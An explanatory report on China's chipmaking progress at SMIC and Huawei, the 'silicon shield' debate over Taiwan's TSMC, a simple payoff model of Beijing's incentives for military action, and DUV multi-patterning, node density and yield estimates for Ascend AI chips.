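# Chinese semiconductor self-sufficiency and what China and its rivals would lose if TSMC's factories stopped

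## What are TSMC, SMIC and the "silicon shield"?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a contract chipmaker, which means it makes chips that other companies design. Its factories, most of them in Taiwan, produce the great majority of the world's most advanced processors, including nearly all of those that train and run large AI models. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), based in Shanghai, is China's largest contract chipmaker, and its technology is several years behind TSMC's. China's government claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking the island by force. The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from such an attack, because so many countries, possibly including China, would suffer if the factories stopped.

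Much of the recent argument about the shield concerns AI accelerators, which are processors built for the large amounts of arithmetic that AI models require. The American company Nvidia dominates the market with its graphics processing units (GPUs). The leading Chinese alternative is Ascend, sold by the telecoms and electronics company Huawei. The amount of calculation a stock of these chips can perform, called "compute", limits how large a model developers can train and how many users they can serve.

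### From design to data centre

Nvidia owns no chip factories, and its annual report filed in February 2026 lists outside suppliers for every stage of manufacture. Huawei publishes far less. Tom's Hardware noted that when Huawei presented its current Ascend range in 2025, it did not disclose who makes the processors or how it packages them. The Huawei column below is therefore based mostly on press reports and a 2026 reconstruction by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware.

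| Step | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Huawei |
| Making the processor wafers | TSMC; some work at Samsung | SMIC; earlier also TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Korean stockpiles and smuggled parts; CXMT and XMC in China |
| Dicing and packaging | TSMC's CoWoS process, plus subcontractors | Undisclosed; candidates include SJ Semiconductor, JCET and Tongfu |
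| Final assembly | Hon Hai, Wistron, Fabrinet | Undisclosed; Huawei designs the systems |

A chip's design is a set of files that specify the position of every transistor and wire. A chip factory, or fab, builds that pattern layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, a lithography scanner projects one layer of the pattern onto the film, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the material underneath. These steps repeat for each layer. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022) puts the whole process at up to 700 steps over a dozen weeks or more.

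Most scanners use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), at 13.5 nanometres, which prints finer patterns in fewer steps. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV scanners. China ordered its first in 2018, but the US government intervened with the Dutch and ASML never delivered it. Export rules still bar such sales. SMIC uses DUV instead, splitting one dense pattern across several exposures, which takes more machine time and gives each layer more chances for errors. Even so, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) judged in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that one DUV model ASML could still sell to China was fully capable of making 7-nanometre-class chips.

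A finished wafer carries many copies of the processor, called dies, which a saw or laser cuts apart in a step called dicing. The yield is the share of dies that work. It drops steeply as dies get larger, because one flaw can ruin a die and a larger die has more room for flaws. If flaws land at random with density D, the probability that a die of area A has none is about e^(−DA). In Epoch AI's worked example, a process that yields 70% on a phone processor of 137 square millimetres would yield about 12% on a die of 800, which is near the largest a scanner can print. AI accelerators use dies at the large end of this range. Huawei shrank its processor dies from about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C, its main chip of 2025, to about 400 in the Ascend 950 of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks SMIC's yields are the likely reason.

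Ordinary memory elsewhere on the circuit board cannot feed such a processor fast enough. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor. Nvidia buys HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. Huawei built up a large stock of Korean HBM before American rules cut off that supply at the end of 2024, and it now sells chips with HBM under its own brand. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported in late November that Huawei had not named the maker of this HBM and that no Chinese manufacturer had yet reached volume production. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC supply a limited amount.

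Advanced packaging joins processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with thousands of fine copper connections. The result is what buyers call a chip. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU combines two large processor dies and eight HBM stacks in this way. TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and US sanctions bar Huawei from using it. The main Chinese substitute comes from SJ Semiconductor, which SMIC and the packaging firm JCET founded in 2014. The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China's race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026) attributed the firm's growth to Chinese chip designers looking for an alternative to CoWoS. SJ Semiconductor held about 85% of the Chinese market for this kind of packaging in 2024, according to TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026), and a single customer accounted for 74% of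 its revenue in the first half of 2025. That customer may well be Huawei, but the prospectus identifies it only as "customer A".

Finally, assemblers mount the packages on circuit boards and fit the boards into racks for data centres. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 GPUs. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by wiring more of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks.

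Huawei has also relied more on foreign suppliers than its list of domestic suppliers suggests. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the research firm TechInsights took apart several Ascend 910Cs and found dies from TSMC and components from Samsung and SK Hynix. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC in breach of US export controls. Ascend chips on sale in 2025 are therefore poor evidence of what China could make alone.

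### What a node label means

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process, or node, with a number in nanometres, such as 7, 5 or 3. The number once roughly matched the length of a transistor's gate, but it hasn't corresponded to any particular feature of the chip for decades. A smaller number still means a newer and denser process, though each company picks its own labels.

Transistor density gives a fairer comparison. Epoch AI puts TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia chose for its new Rubin GPUs, at roughly 224 million transistors per square millimetre. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, reaches 113 million. Nanometre labels are used loosely. The name N+3 doesn't include one, and Epoch AI describes the process as a 7-nanometre node in one passage and a 5–7 nanometre equivalent in another. Below, "advanced" production means the 7-nanometre class or finer. Both TSMC and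 SMIC have advanced fabs by that definition, but TSMC's best process is about twice as dense as SMIC's.

### Why Taiwan came to dominate

Taiwan's government set out to build a chip industry in the 1970s. In 1976 it persuaded the American company RCA to transfer its technology, and a state research institute sent engineers to RCA for training before opening a demonstration factory at home. Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 to make chips only for other companies, which was unusual because a firm that wanted to sell chips generally had to own a fab. TSMC's customers could avoid that expense without worrying that their manufacturer would compete with them.

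TSMC's lead helped it stay ahead. Each node needs a more expensive factory than the last. A manufacturer that pools orders from Apple, Nvidia, AMD and many others can keep such a factory full, and practice on all those wafers raises its yields. Most rivals stopped pursuing the newest nodes, leaving Samsung and Intel as the main competitors. By 2022 TSMC was making 92% of the most advanced chips, according to the Stimson Center. The center also cited an informal industry estimate that TSMC would end that year with about a hundred EUV machines, compared with 30 at Samsung and 20 at Intel. Working habits probably helped too. Domino Theory, a magazine that covers Taiwan, reports Chang's remark that a machine that fails at one in the morning is repaired at two in Taiwan but the next day in America. TSMC has since begun production in Arizona, but its newest processes and most of its capacity remain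 in Taiwan.

### The American export controls

Huawei was a major customer of TSMC until 2020, when the United States barred chipmakers worldwide from using American equipment or software to make chips for Huawei without a licence. TSMC's fabs depend on such equipment, so it stopped supplying Huawei. On October 7, 2022, the United States extended the restrictions to China as a whole. The new rules required licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, or to sell tools to Chinese fabs making processors at the 14- or 16-nanometre node or below. They also restricted Americans from helping those fabs. Later rules tightened the limits and added high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

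### Two versions of the shield

The term "silicon shield" goes back to *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, a September 2000 newspaper article by a technology journalist (Addison, 2000). Addison argued that an attack on Taiwan would choke the supply of computers and networking equipment and destroy trillions of dollars in the value of American, Japanese and European technology companies. He thought that with so much at stake, the United States would very probably fight. He compared this to the Gulf War, which he attributed more to Kuwait's oil than to its freedom. In the article, Chinese leaders must weigh the damage to others and the American response, but China's own need for Taiwanese chips hardly comes up.

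That need became central later. In a 2025 Asia Times article, Denny Roy of the East-West Center, a research institute in Honolulu, called Chinese restraint the "updated version" of the theory. The Stimson Center applies the term "silicon shield" only to China's dependence. The term therefore covers two claims. The first is that China holds back because a war would cut off chips its economy needs. The second is that the United States defends Taiwan because it needs the chips, and the prospect of that defence deters China.

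Different events weaken each version. A TSMC plant in Arizona mainly reduces America's need for Taiwan, while a new SMIC production line mainly reduces China's. This report focuses on the first version because it is the one that Chinese chipmaking can undo.

The silicon shield has weakened, but calling it outdated goes a little too far. Specialists whom Domino Theory interviewed in 2024 generally held that view, partly because export controls already kept TSMC's advanced chips from many Chinese buyers. China had lost access to the best AI accelerators but could still get many other Taiwanese chips. Taiwan supplied about 36% of China's imported chips, by the magazine's own figure, and Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that the Chinese phone makers Xiaomi and Oppo were having processors made at TSMC.

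A more basic objection is that Beijing does not decide about Taiwan on such grounds. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2023 that semiconductors would neither bring on an invasion nor prevent one. Roy cites Hong Kong, which many observers in the early 1980s expected China to leave under British administration because it made money for China. Beijing took it back in 1997 anyway. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, grants that Taiwan's chip industry makes using force more damaging to China, but doubts that this amounts to a shield, since China would still want unification. That seems the most defensible reading, though the prospect of that damage can still affect when and how a government acts.

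How much each side would lose if TSMC's factories stopped depends on how much it needs their chips, and that balance has been shifting as China makes more of its own. SMIC now makes AI processors in quantity, though Huawei's output remains a small fraction of Nvidia's. American developers still rely on Taiwan for nearly all of theirs. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that export controls may already be eroding Taiwan's protection by cutting China off from the chips whose loss was supposed to deter it.

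## Does Chinese chip progress make war over Taiwan more attractive to Beijing, or less?

As China makes more chips at home, it would gain less by capturing TSMC's factories and lose less if a war destroyed them. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether China could take the factories in working order. If it probably could not, progress at SMIC and Huawei reduces what Beijing would lose in a war. That is far from enough to make war attractive, because Taiwan's political value and the general losses from fighting are likely to matter much more than chips.

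### The warning about dependence

In May 2020, as the United States was cutting Huawei off from TSMC, Ben Thompson wrote in *Chips and Geopolitics*, an article in his technology business newsletter Stratechery, that China could end up with its own chip supplier and still be able to threaten America's supplier. He also warned that year that the cut-off would make TSMC less of a deterrent to war. Both countries needed the company, and a war would almost certainly wreck some of its capacity, but China would have less to fear from that if it could no longer buy TSMC's chips.

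He returned to the subject in Stratechery's *Chips and China* in October 2022, three weeks after Washington extended its restrictions to China as a whole. If China can't have the most advanced chips, he asked, "what use is TSMC to China?" He now thought his earlier warning had been too mild. China would have more reason to target TSMC as its own industry grew, even if it only learned to make older kinds of chip. America could fall back on Intel for advanced processors, though Intel was three to five years behind TSMC. America had much less to fall back on for the basic chips used in cars and appliances. American fabs held 9% of the market for chips above 45 nanometres in 2019 and 6% of the market between 28 and 45.

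In February 2025, Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* that the American AI industry depended completely on TSMC, while Chinese companies were learning to manage with SMIC, Huawei's Ascend chips and unusually efficient models. American policy had made China less dependent on Taiwan just as the AI boom made America more dependent. He wanted to reverse this by letting Chinese companies buy from TSMC and Nvidia again. He somewhat overstated China's independence, since many of the Ascend chips then in use contained dies from TSMC, but SMIC's later growth has made his description more accurate.

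*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) draws the same contrast for AI alone. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper argues that a Chinese invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's, and could even reverse the West's lead in AI chips and give China a decisive advantage. China could gain that advantage even with fewer chips than before, if its rivals lost more.

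Their main evidence is that China spends as much on its chip industry every year as the 2022 CHIPS Act allocated in total to chipmaking in the United States (more than $50 billion). But spending is a poor measure of output, and they don't estimate either side's loss. They are probably still right about the direction, because American developers rely heavily on TSMC.

Losing less than its rival from a TSMC shutdown gives Beijing a motive for war only if it values the damage to that rival. Thompson argued in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (January 2026) that if the United States alone had AI that conferred an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would change to putting TSMC out of operation.

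### The chip part of Beijing's payoff

A small model shows what these arguments assume. Suppose that China takes military action which stops TSMC's factories from supplying the rest of the world. Measure each outcome against leaving Taiwan alone, and define:

- s: China's self-sufficiency, meaning the share of its own chip needs that it meets with domestic production, from 0 to 1
- q: the probability that China captures the fabs in working order
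- V(s): the value of working fabs to China
- L(s): China's loss of chips if the war destroys the fabs
- R: the loss to China's rival, here the United States and its allies
- r: the weight Beijing gives to that loss, which is zero if it doesn't care

The chip part of Beijing's payoff is

qV(s) − (1 − q)L(s) + rR

The first term represents the seizure motive, the wish to capture the fabs and use them. The second represents the restraint that the silicon shield is supposed to provide. The third represents the spoiler motive, the wish to deprive a rival of the fabs' output. This third term does not depend on q, because the rival loses its supply whether or not the attacker can use the fabs.

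Both V and L fall as China makes more of its own chips. Suppose a small increase in s lowers each of them by the same amount, k. The expected gain from capture then falls by qk, while the expected loss from destruction falls by (1 − q)k. The payoff changes by

(1 − q)k − qk = (1 − 2q)k

This is positive exactly when q is below one half, meaning that the factories are less likely to be captured than destroyed. Self-sufficiency then makes action more attractive to Beijing, because it lowers China's expected loss from destruction by more than it lowers the expected gain from capture. It makes action less attractive if capture is the likelier outcome.

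The following example uses invented numbers, with V and L both equal to 100(1 − s) and rR fixed at 60.

| s | q | Expected gain, qV | Expected loss, (1 − q)L | rR | Chip payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 8 | 72 | 60 | −4 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 36 | 60 | 28 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 56 | 24 | 60 | 92 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 28 | 12 | 60 | 76 |

If China has a one-in-ten chance of capturing the fabs, raising self-sufficiency from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers its expected gain by 4 points and its expected loss by 36, so the payoff rises from −4 to 28. With a seven-in-ten chance, the same progress lowers the expected gain by 28 points and reduces the expected loss by only 12, so the payoff falls from 92 to 76. Even at 0.6 self-sufficiency, action is still far more attractive with a seven-in-ten chance of capture than with a one-in-ten chance. A good chance of capturing the fabs would tempt Beijing more than any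 amount of progress at SMIC.

The result depends heavily on the spoiler motive. If r is zero and q is 0.1, greater self-sufficiency raises the payoff from −64 to −32, but the payoff never becomes positive, however many chips China makes. With rR at 60, it crosses zero when s reaches 0.25.

The threshold is one half only if V and L fall by the same amount. If V falls by a and L by b, the threshold becomes b/(a + b). For example, if the value of capture fell by twice as much as the loss from destruction, self-sufficiency would make action more attractive only if q were below one third.

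Most writers put q well below either figure. Thompson assumes that an invasion would destroy TSMC. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, think that captured fabs would produce nothing without Dutch lithography machines, German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals, so they conclude that each Chinese step towards self-sufficiency weakens deterrence. By their reasoning, q could also rise if China learned to make the machines and chemicals as well as the chips, because it would have a better chance of running the fabs it captured. That would make action more attractive still.

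### When chips stop mattering

Chips are only part of Beijing's decision. Let P be the value Beijing places on taking Taiwan for political reasons, and C the total harm from war unrelated to chips, such as deaths, sanctions, lost trade and the danger of nuclear escalation. Beijing's full payoff from war is P − C plus its gain or loss from chips.

In the example with q at 0.1, the chip part rises from −4 to 28. That changes the sign of the total, and so Beijing's decision, only if P − C is between −28 and 4, which means everything else nearly balances. If P − C is −300, the total rises from −304 to −272 and Beijing stays at peace. If P − C is +300, Beijing goes to war at either level of self-sufficiency.

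Nobody has good numbers for P or C, but both are probably large. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The China Reckoning, With Rush Doshi*, Doshi, a China specialist, cited a Bloomberg estimate of $10 trillion in global disruption from a Taiwan war. China would bear only part of that. In 2022 Thompson still doubted that a war would happen, mainly because the American and Chinese economies were so intertwined that it would ruin both.

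The political scientist Dale Copeland made a similar judgement in *When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland, 2022). He argued that sanctions like those on Russia would devastate China's economy, and that Beijing's awareness of this was already holding it back. He cited its response to the August 2022 visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. China held large military exercises, but it limited its economic response mostly to Taiwanese farm exports and left semiconductors alone. This is consistent with a government that cares about its chip supply, but it doesn't show what Beijing would do in a crisis it considered more serious.

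The economic cost of a war to China may also be smaller than people assume. *The paradox of wartime commerce* (Grinberg 2026) disputes the common belief that trade stops when countries go to war. If China expected to keep much of its trade, it would have less to fear from fighting. Beijing might also accept the economic losses for the sake of political gains, as it seems to have done in Hong Kong.

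The chip terms probably matter more in limited actions than in a full invasion. A blockade, for instance, could interrupt TSMC's exports while harming China much less than a landing would. C would be smaller, and so would P because Taiwan would remain outside Beijing's control, so a change of 32 points could matter more.

### Does trade restrain war or provoke it?

The dispute over chips repeats an older one about trade. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that commerce softens relations between peoples, and Immanuel Kant expected the commercial spirit to prove incompatible with war. Shortly before the First World War, Norman Angell argued that economic ties had made war between great powers too costly. Scholars call this the liberal view. Realists reply that dependence makes a country vulnerable. Albert Hirschman showed in 1945 how a country can use a partner's greater dependence to coerce it, and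 later realists argued that countries may fight to escape such dependence. In the model, liberals focus on L, the trade that war would destroy, and realists on V, the supplies that war might secure.

Statistical studies long failed to settle whether economic interdependence reduces conflict. Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, examined pairs of countries between 1870 and 1938, using data that included 270 militarised disputes and 14 wars. According to *On Economic Interdependence and War* (Morelli and Sonno, 2017), she found that equal dependence lowered the risk of conflict, while heavier reliance on a trading relationship tended to raise it. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that interdependence reduced conflict. Much of the disagreement came from how they measured interdependence. Oneal and Russett compared trade with the size of each economy, whereas Barbieri used each partner's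 share of a country's total trade.

Cause and effect were also hard to separate, since friendly countries trade more and wars interrupt trade. Ling Feng, Qiuyue Huang, Zhiyuan Li and Christopher Meissner got around this by studying the growth of air freight. Aircraft helped trade most between countries whose sea routes were long and roundabout. Lithuania and Iraq, for example, are 14,000 kilometres apart by sea and under 3,000 by air. That difference has little to do with politics, so it gives a cleaner test of how trade affects conflict. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, by Meissner and a co-author for the American think tank CSIS, reports the team's estimate that doubling the trade between two countries lowers their probability of armed conflict by about 30%. The effect was largest in East and Southeast Asia.

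This is good evidence that the liberal view holds on average, but the 30% figure doesn't apply directly to Taiwan, because it covers all goods and many pairs of countries, few of which claim each other's territory. A 2008 study that Morelli and Sonno replicated is more relevant. It found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded more with each other, and more likely to if they traded more with everyone else. Alternative suppliers make any one partner easier to lose, and SMIC is such a supplier for China, though a domestic one.

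Copeland argues that leaders care more about the trade they expect in future than about current trade, which both sides of the old debate mistakenly focus on. In his theory, a country that depends heavily on others will keep the peace while it expects access to continue. If it comes to expect a cut-off, it foresees economic and then military decline, and war may look like the better choice.

One of his examples imagines a country with a national product of 100 if it doesn't trade and 110 if it does. If its partner cut it off, its product would fall to 85 because it had specialised for trade. To extend the example, suppose war would leave it with 95. If it believes trade will continue with probability p, it prefers peace when 110p + 85(1 − p) is greater than 95, or when p is above 0.4. The same country with the same current trade could therefore prefer peace or war, depending on how likely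 it thinks trade is to continue.

In August 2022 Copeland applied this to Taiwan. He thought China's ability to catch up with the United States depended on Taiwanese chips, much as Japan's position had depended on foreign oil before the American embargo of 1941. If Chinese officials suspected that Washington would cut off the chips, they might decide to take the island at once. Six weeks later the United States restricted China's access to the most advanced chips. China has not invaded in the four years since. That is only modest evidence against a strong version of the theory, because the controls were partial.

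Another reason for the restraint may be that a country can adjust to a cut-off. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), a review of Copeland's book, Patrick Shea objected that the country in the example could rebuild the industries it had given up and return from 85 to 100, which in the extended example is better than war. China's chip programme is an adjustment of this kind. On this reasoning, domestic progress makes a cut-off less frightening and so weakens the motive that worries Copeland.

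Copeland's historical evidence is also less decisive than it looks. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate*, he studied 40 periods of great-power conflict between 1790 and 1991 and found that economic interdependence played a moderate to strong part in 30 of them. Morelli and Sonno object that a sample of conflicts leaves out the cases in which trade kept the peace, and those cases would favour the liberals. Benjamin Fordham, another reviewer, argued that Copeland had improved the liberal theory instead of replacing it. In Fordham's view, what countries stood to lose from war was always future trade, and current trade was just a convenient way to measure that. His reading seems right, so L and V should both reflect what Beijing expects over the coming years.

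### Thompson and Copeland in one equation

Thompson and Copeland both think it dangerous to cut China off from Taiwanese chips. Thompson worries that China would no longer mind losing the fabs, while Copeland worries that it would want them more. The model can account for both concerns if it includes how much China can buy in peacetime.

Let N(s) be the value of the chips that China needs and can't make, and let a now stand for the share of them it can buy from Taiwan. If war destroys the fabs, China loses what it was buying, so L = aN. If it captures them intact, it gains the chips that it could not buy, so V = (1 − a)N. (This assumes that captured fabs would fill the whole gap.) The chip payoff then simplifies to

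N(s)(q − a) + rR

The earlier example had V equal to L, which corresponds to a = 0.5.

In this version, reducing China's access always makes action more attractive. The effect is largest when China makes few chips of its own and N is large. A fraction q of the effect comes through Copeland's mechanism and 1 − q through Thompson's. If q, the chance of capture, is one in ten, nine tenths of the danger from a cut-off comes from China having less to lose.

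Self-sufficiency now makes action more attractive only when a, the share of its missing chips that China can still buy, is greater than q, its chance of capturing the fabs. Under a complete embargo, a is zero. China then has no Taiwanese supply to lose, and making more of its own chips can only reduce its interest in taking the fabs.

The answer therefore probably differs between kinds of chip. Export controls make *a* low for advanced AI processors, though not zero, since Washington has cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, according to Pham and Scholten. Because *q* is also low, further progress by Huawei changes this part of the calculation only a little. For less restricted chips, such as phone processors, *a* is high, and replacing Taiwanese supply removes more of the restraint. Ascend production, the focus of some discussions, may therefore matter less to China's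 own losses than production of these less restricted chips.

### Uncertainty, timing and the other side's reaction

Beijing can only estimate these values. In the original example, with s at 0.2, raising q from 0.1 to 0.3 lifts the payoff from −4 to 28, the same increase as raising self-sufficiency from 0.2 to 0.6. A modest error in estimating the chance of capture could therefore outweigh years of progress in chipmaking. Leaders may also not decide by expected value alone. A government that fears for its survival might avoid a war with a favourable expected value if the worst outcomes were bad enough.

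Timing can reverse the conclusion. If self-sufficiency will raise the payoff from −4 to 28 over several years, and nothing else changes, Beijing does better by waiting. But the other terms change as well. If new fabs in America and elsewhere reduce rR from 60 to 20 over the same years, the later payoff is −12, which is worse than the −4 from acting at the start. A country in that position is losing its chance to hurt its rival, even as its own exposure falls.

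Thompson argues in Stratechery that China has had good reason to wait because its military and industrial position improves every year. An American lead in military AI could make it prudent for China to move sooner, particularly if the chips behind that lead came from Taiwan. Pham and Scholten acknowledge that their case for keeping China dependent assumes the risk of war is spread fairly evenly over time. Someone who thought the risk was concentrated in the next few years might reasonably prefer to hold China back now, since credible estimates put a working Chinese EUV machine no earlier than 2030.

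The model's most serious omission is a second decision-maker. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) models a dispute between two governments that can bargain before they fight. Each knows how much its own side would lose in a war but can't be sure how much the other would. The government with more to lose makes a concession to keep the peace, so both have an incentive to understate their potential losses. If both understate them too far, the negotiation fails and war follows.

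In this model, the probability of peace depends on the two countries' combined losses from war, while the difference between their losses determines who concedes. Mayer and colleagues use the model to study American tariffs on Chinese goods. Depending less on China improves America's bargaining position but raises the risk of war, because America has less reason to hold back. Mayer and colleagues estimate that this risk lowers the best American tariff from 13% to 8% when the chance of settling disputes peacefully is high.

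Their calculations don't include Taiwanese fabs, but the same reasoning applies. If China needs TSMC less and America's need stays the same, combined losses fall and war becomes more likely. If America's need grows at the same time, as Thompson describes, combined losses might not fall at all. The main result would then be that China gains bargaining power and Washington concedes more over Taiwan to avoid a war. This may be more likely than the destruction of TSMC.

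America's dependence could also make war less attractive to Beijing. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that when trade makes fighting costlier for one side, its enemy may become more willing to escalate, so the net effect on war is uncertain. Washington might give way to avoid losing the fabs, or it might defend Taiwan more firmly for the same reason. In the second case, a larger R raises C as well as rR, since China would face a more determined opponent. Building fabs in Arizona would reduce both. Pham and Scholten worry that a United States that could do without Taiwan's factories would have less reason to fight for the island, though it would also be a less tempting target for a spoiler.

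## How good are the AI processors China can make, and how many?

China now makes AI processors in large numbers, but each is much slower than a current Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production at 1.5 million Ascend chips, about a quarter of Nvidia's number, with less than 4% of the total compute of Nvidia's chips. Much of the gap exists because SMIC has no EUV machines, so its transistors are less dense and its yields are low. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory explains much of the rest. But Goldman Sachs expects Chinese fabs to meet 66% of the country's demand for advanced wafers in 2035, up from 8% in 2025.

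### Making 7-nanometre chips without EUV

SMIC's best scanners use immersion lithography. A thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer focuses the 193-nanometre light, so the scanner can print smaller patterns (Lee, 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). Even so, one exposure can't print parallel lines with a pitch (the distance from one line to the same point on the next) much below about 80 nanometres. The finest wires in SMIC's newest process have a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, so SMIC has to print a coarser pattern and then divide it.

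The scanner first prints a row of temporary ridges. Another machine coats them with a thin film, and an etching step strips the film from every horizontal surface, leaving it only on the two sides of each ridge. A further etch removes the ridges and leaves two walls of film for each one, so the lines are now half as far apart. This procedure is called double patterning, and repeating it on the walls to halve the spacing again is called quadruple patterning.

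For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor and inferred where SMIC had used each method. The transistors' fins, thin upright strips of silicon that carry the current, appear to start as a pattern with a pitch of 128 nanometres, which quadruple patterning reduces to 32. The lowest layer of wiring also needs quadruple patterning, but the two layers above it, with pitches of 38 and 40 nanometres, need only double patterning.

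Each division adds coating and etching steps. The side walls also form closed loops around the ridges, so the scanner must make further exposures to cut them into separate wires. These extra steps take time, so a fab with a fixed number of DUV scanners finishes fewer wafers a month as its patterns get finer.

They also make alignment harder. Each new exposure must land within a few nanometres of the earlier ones, or it may cut the wrong wire or leave two wires joined. According to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, these placement errors get worse as a manufacturer pushes DUV further. Errors also carry over from one step to the next. If the original ridges are slightly too wide, the final lines come out uneven. Ahmad and Wagner found that the finest wires alternated between about 21.5 and 24 nanometres in width.

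Small losses at each step add up. Suppose, for illustration, that every extra step ruins one die in 500. Fifty extra steps would then ruin about 10% of the dies, on top of any defects the process would have had anyway.

### How advanced is SMIC's newest process?

SMIC first used its newest process, N+3, to make the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones of late 2025. Some reports had described N+3 as a 5-nanometre process, but Nikkei's sources called it a 7-nanometre process that Huawei and SMIC meant to perform like a 5-nanometre one. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) concluded from a teardown that N+3 was a scaled-down version of SMIC's existing 7-nanometre technology and considerably less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

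Ahmad and Wagner's measurements support that. They compared the Kirin 9030 with a cheap MediaTek phone chip that TSMC made on N6, an improved 7-nanometre process. The N+4 and N+5 figures below are their projections of what SMIC could do next without EUV, and the N3P figure is from Epoch AI.

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Uses EUV |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 108 | Yes |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | No |
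| SMIC N+4 (projected) | 138 | No |
| SMIC N+5 (projected) | 164 | No |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Yes |

N+3 is slightly denser than N6, a real achievement with DUV alone. But N+4 would only match TSMC's N5, which TSMC used to make Huawei's flagship phone chip in 2020, before the American cut-off. Huawei's best phone chip of 2025 therefore came from a less dense process than its best of 2020. Ahmad and Wagner think each change needed for N+4 is plausible, but that the changes together make it a harder step than N+3 was, with more layers needing quadruple patterning.

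The chips are also worse than their transistor density suggests. The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the processor in a three-year-old flagship Android phone. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Part of that difference comes from Huawei's core designs and part from SMIC's process, but phone tests can't show how much each contributes. Data centres that use less efficient chips need more electricity for the same work.

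Huawei gets around the density limit by stacking circuits vertically, a method it calls LogicFolding. It splits one block of logic between two dies and bonds them face to face, so some signals travel a short distance between the dies instead of a long distance across one. Li and Ma (2026), in *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*, reported the launch of the first such processor on September 7, 2026. A teardown covered in Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* confirmed the stacked design.

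Huawei reports that folding raised density by 54%, cut power by 41% and raised peak clock speed by 13%. Epoch AI points out that the power and speed figures come from different settings, so the chip can't deliver both at once. The density figure divides the number of transistors in both layers by the area of one. It is a fair measure of what fits in a phone, but it doesn't mean SMIC can print finer transistors. Each stacked chip also uses more of SMIC's wafers.

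### Yield and the size of the die

SMIC doesn't publish its yields. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy expected N+3 to have significant yield problems because of its very fine wiring (3DTested, *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*). The newest estimate, from a Goldman Sachs model, puts SMIC's yield on advanced wafers at 23% in 2026, rising to 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2035 (Kim, 2026, *CXMT to Be Self-Sufficient for Half of DRAM Needs by 2028*). TSMC's yield can exceed 90%, depending on the chip's design and size.

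Huawei's change to smaller dies, from about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C to about 400 in the Ascend 950, makes a large difference in the yield formula, Y = exp(−DA). With an illustrative defect density D of 0.2 per square centimetre, and the area A in square centimetres:

- 910C die: exp(−0.2 × 6.65) = exp(−1.33), or about 26%
- 950 die: exp(−0.2 × 4.00) = exp(−0.80), or about 45%

More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres or 143 of 400, allowing for waste at the curved edge. Multiplying by the yields gives about 21 good dies of the larger size or 64 of the smaller. Each chip uses two dies, so one wafer supplies roughly 11 of the older chips or 32 of the newer ones.

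SMIC's true defect density may well be higher than 0.2 defects per square centimetre. Epoch AI's example of a phone processor that yields 70% implies 0.26. Goldman's yield figure of 23% would imply 0.37 if it applied to a die of 400 square millimetres.

| Defects per cm² | Yield at 665 mm² | Yield at 400 mm² | 910C chips per wafer | 950 chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
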